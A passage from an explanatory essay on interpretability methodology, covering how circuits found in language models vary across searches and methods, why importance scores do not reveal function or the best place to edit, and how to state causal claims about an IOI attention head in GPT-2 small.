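*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports similar results in five Pythia models that learned from ordinary text. The task was to repeat a token from earlier in a sequence. The study grouped tokens by how common they were and searched for a circuit three times per group in each model, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, even when the searches used the same group of tokens. But connections found with only one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained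 to use two separate rules.

The scoring method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that one method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

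A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the mixed data had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit consisted mostly of connections from these two separate circuits.

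A circuit found on one variant of a task may not work on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs.

A researcher who has found one faithful circuit should call it "a circuit" for the task, not "the circuit". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Repeating the search is a practical way to start, because components that appear in most runs are less likely to have been found by chance.

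### Importance is not function

Even if a circuit were unique, we would not know what each part does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Disabling a transistor often had no effect or stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but this didn't show what those transistors did.

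These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of binary addition, that are not specific to Donkey Kong, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording called the finding misleading and thought it unlikely to generalise to other games.

A specificity control would not have caught this mistake, because disabling these transistors did stop one game and leave the others running. To learn a transistor's function, we need to know how its output depends on its inputs and what the rest of the chip does with that output. Knowing that a transistor is part of an adder would also help us predict which new programs will fail without it.

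To support a claim that an attention head copies names, a researcher should check that the head attends to a name and raises that name's score, and that it still does both when the name changes. An ablation score shows only how much the answer depends on the head.

### The best place to edit

An important component is not always the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a sentence with noise, tested which layers could restore the fact, and then edited MLP weights in those layers to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues edited the same facts in different layers and found that a layer's restoration score for a fact barely predicted how well an edit there would work.

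Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit. In one, the edited model had to produce the original fact from a noisy input. Restoration scores were related to success on this edit, although the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. The edit resembles the restoration test, since both involve recovering the right answer from a corrupted subject. An ordinary edit must produce a new answer from a clean subject, and may work in a layer that does not store the old one.

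Later work gives localisation a more limited role. Phillip Guo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), found that localisation could help when it identified the components that look up a fact. Edits to those components were more robust to changes in wording and harder to reverse by further training than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

An importance score is most useful for planning an edit when the edit makes the same kind of change as the measurement. Shah and colleagues used ablation scores to choose eight filters in an image classifier, and ablating those filters had the intended effect. But a researcher planning to rewrite weights should test the rewrite itself and check its effect on unrelated tasks, since many important MLP blocks support several tasks.

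### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Each step from a score to a broader claim depends on assumptions. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for a measurement to answer a causal question, such as the condition that a patch did not activate a hidden pathway.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) chose ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and checked how often they stated the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three others partly did so.

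They also had two people code 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections, and either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

The second audit is much weaker than it sounds, because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The first audit used the papers' main text, but it had a single coder and a sample that Lin and Liu chose deliberately. They present this audit as support for their position, not as an estimate for the whole field. A missing section doesn't mean that researchers ignored the problem. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran several tests of their IOI circuit beyond faithfulness.

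There seems to be no published reply to the audit yet. Lin and Liu themselves consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science, and they answer that their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims. They want such papers to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They recognise that a required section could become a formality, so a short list with one real test may be more useful than a long list with none.

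### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a draft paper says, "Head 9.9 identifies the indirect object in GPT-2 small," and its evidence is a large drop in the logit difference after patching the head. The table gives the details a reader would need, with invented numbers.

| What to state | Details for head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| Unit | The head's output at the last token |
| Baseline | Its output on a matched sentence with three unrelated names |
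| Direction of test | Removal from a clean run, with later components free to respond |
| Outcome measure | Logit for the right name minus logit for the wrong one, averaged over sentences |
| Inputs | 1,000 sentences from 15 IOI templates, none of them used to select the head |
| Result | A drop of 0.8, from 3.5 to 2.7, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Control for location | The same replacement in each of the other heads in layer 9, except the known name mover 9.6, gives a drop of at most 0.1 |
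| Control for size | Adding a shuffled version of the same change gives a drop of 0.05 |

These measurements don't support the word "identifies", because none of them tests what the head computes. Even to claim that the head copies names, as a name mover head should, the researcher would need to patch in activations from sentences where other names are correct and check that the model's preference shifts towards the correct name each time.

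The original sentence also suggests that head 9.9 performs this function alone, although 9.6 and 10.0 have similar effects. The researcher could repeat the test with later heads frozen, in case backup heads hid part of the effect, and report both numbers.

With the evidence in the table, the researcher could write:

"On new sentences from 15 IOI templates, we replaced the output of head 9.9 at the last token with its output on matched sentences containing three unrelated names, and let the change affect later components. This lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.8 logits on average (95% interval 0.75 to 0.85). The same replacement in other heads of layer 9, excluding 9.6, lowered the lead by at most 0.1, and a shuffled change of the same size lowered it by 0.05. The output of head 9.9 therefore contributes to GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name on sentences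 of this kind."
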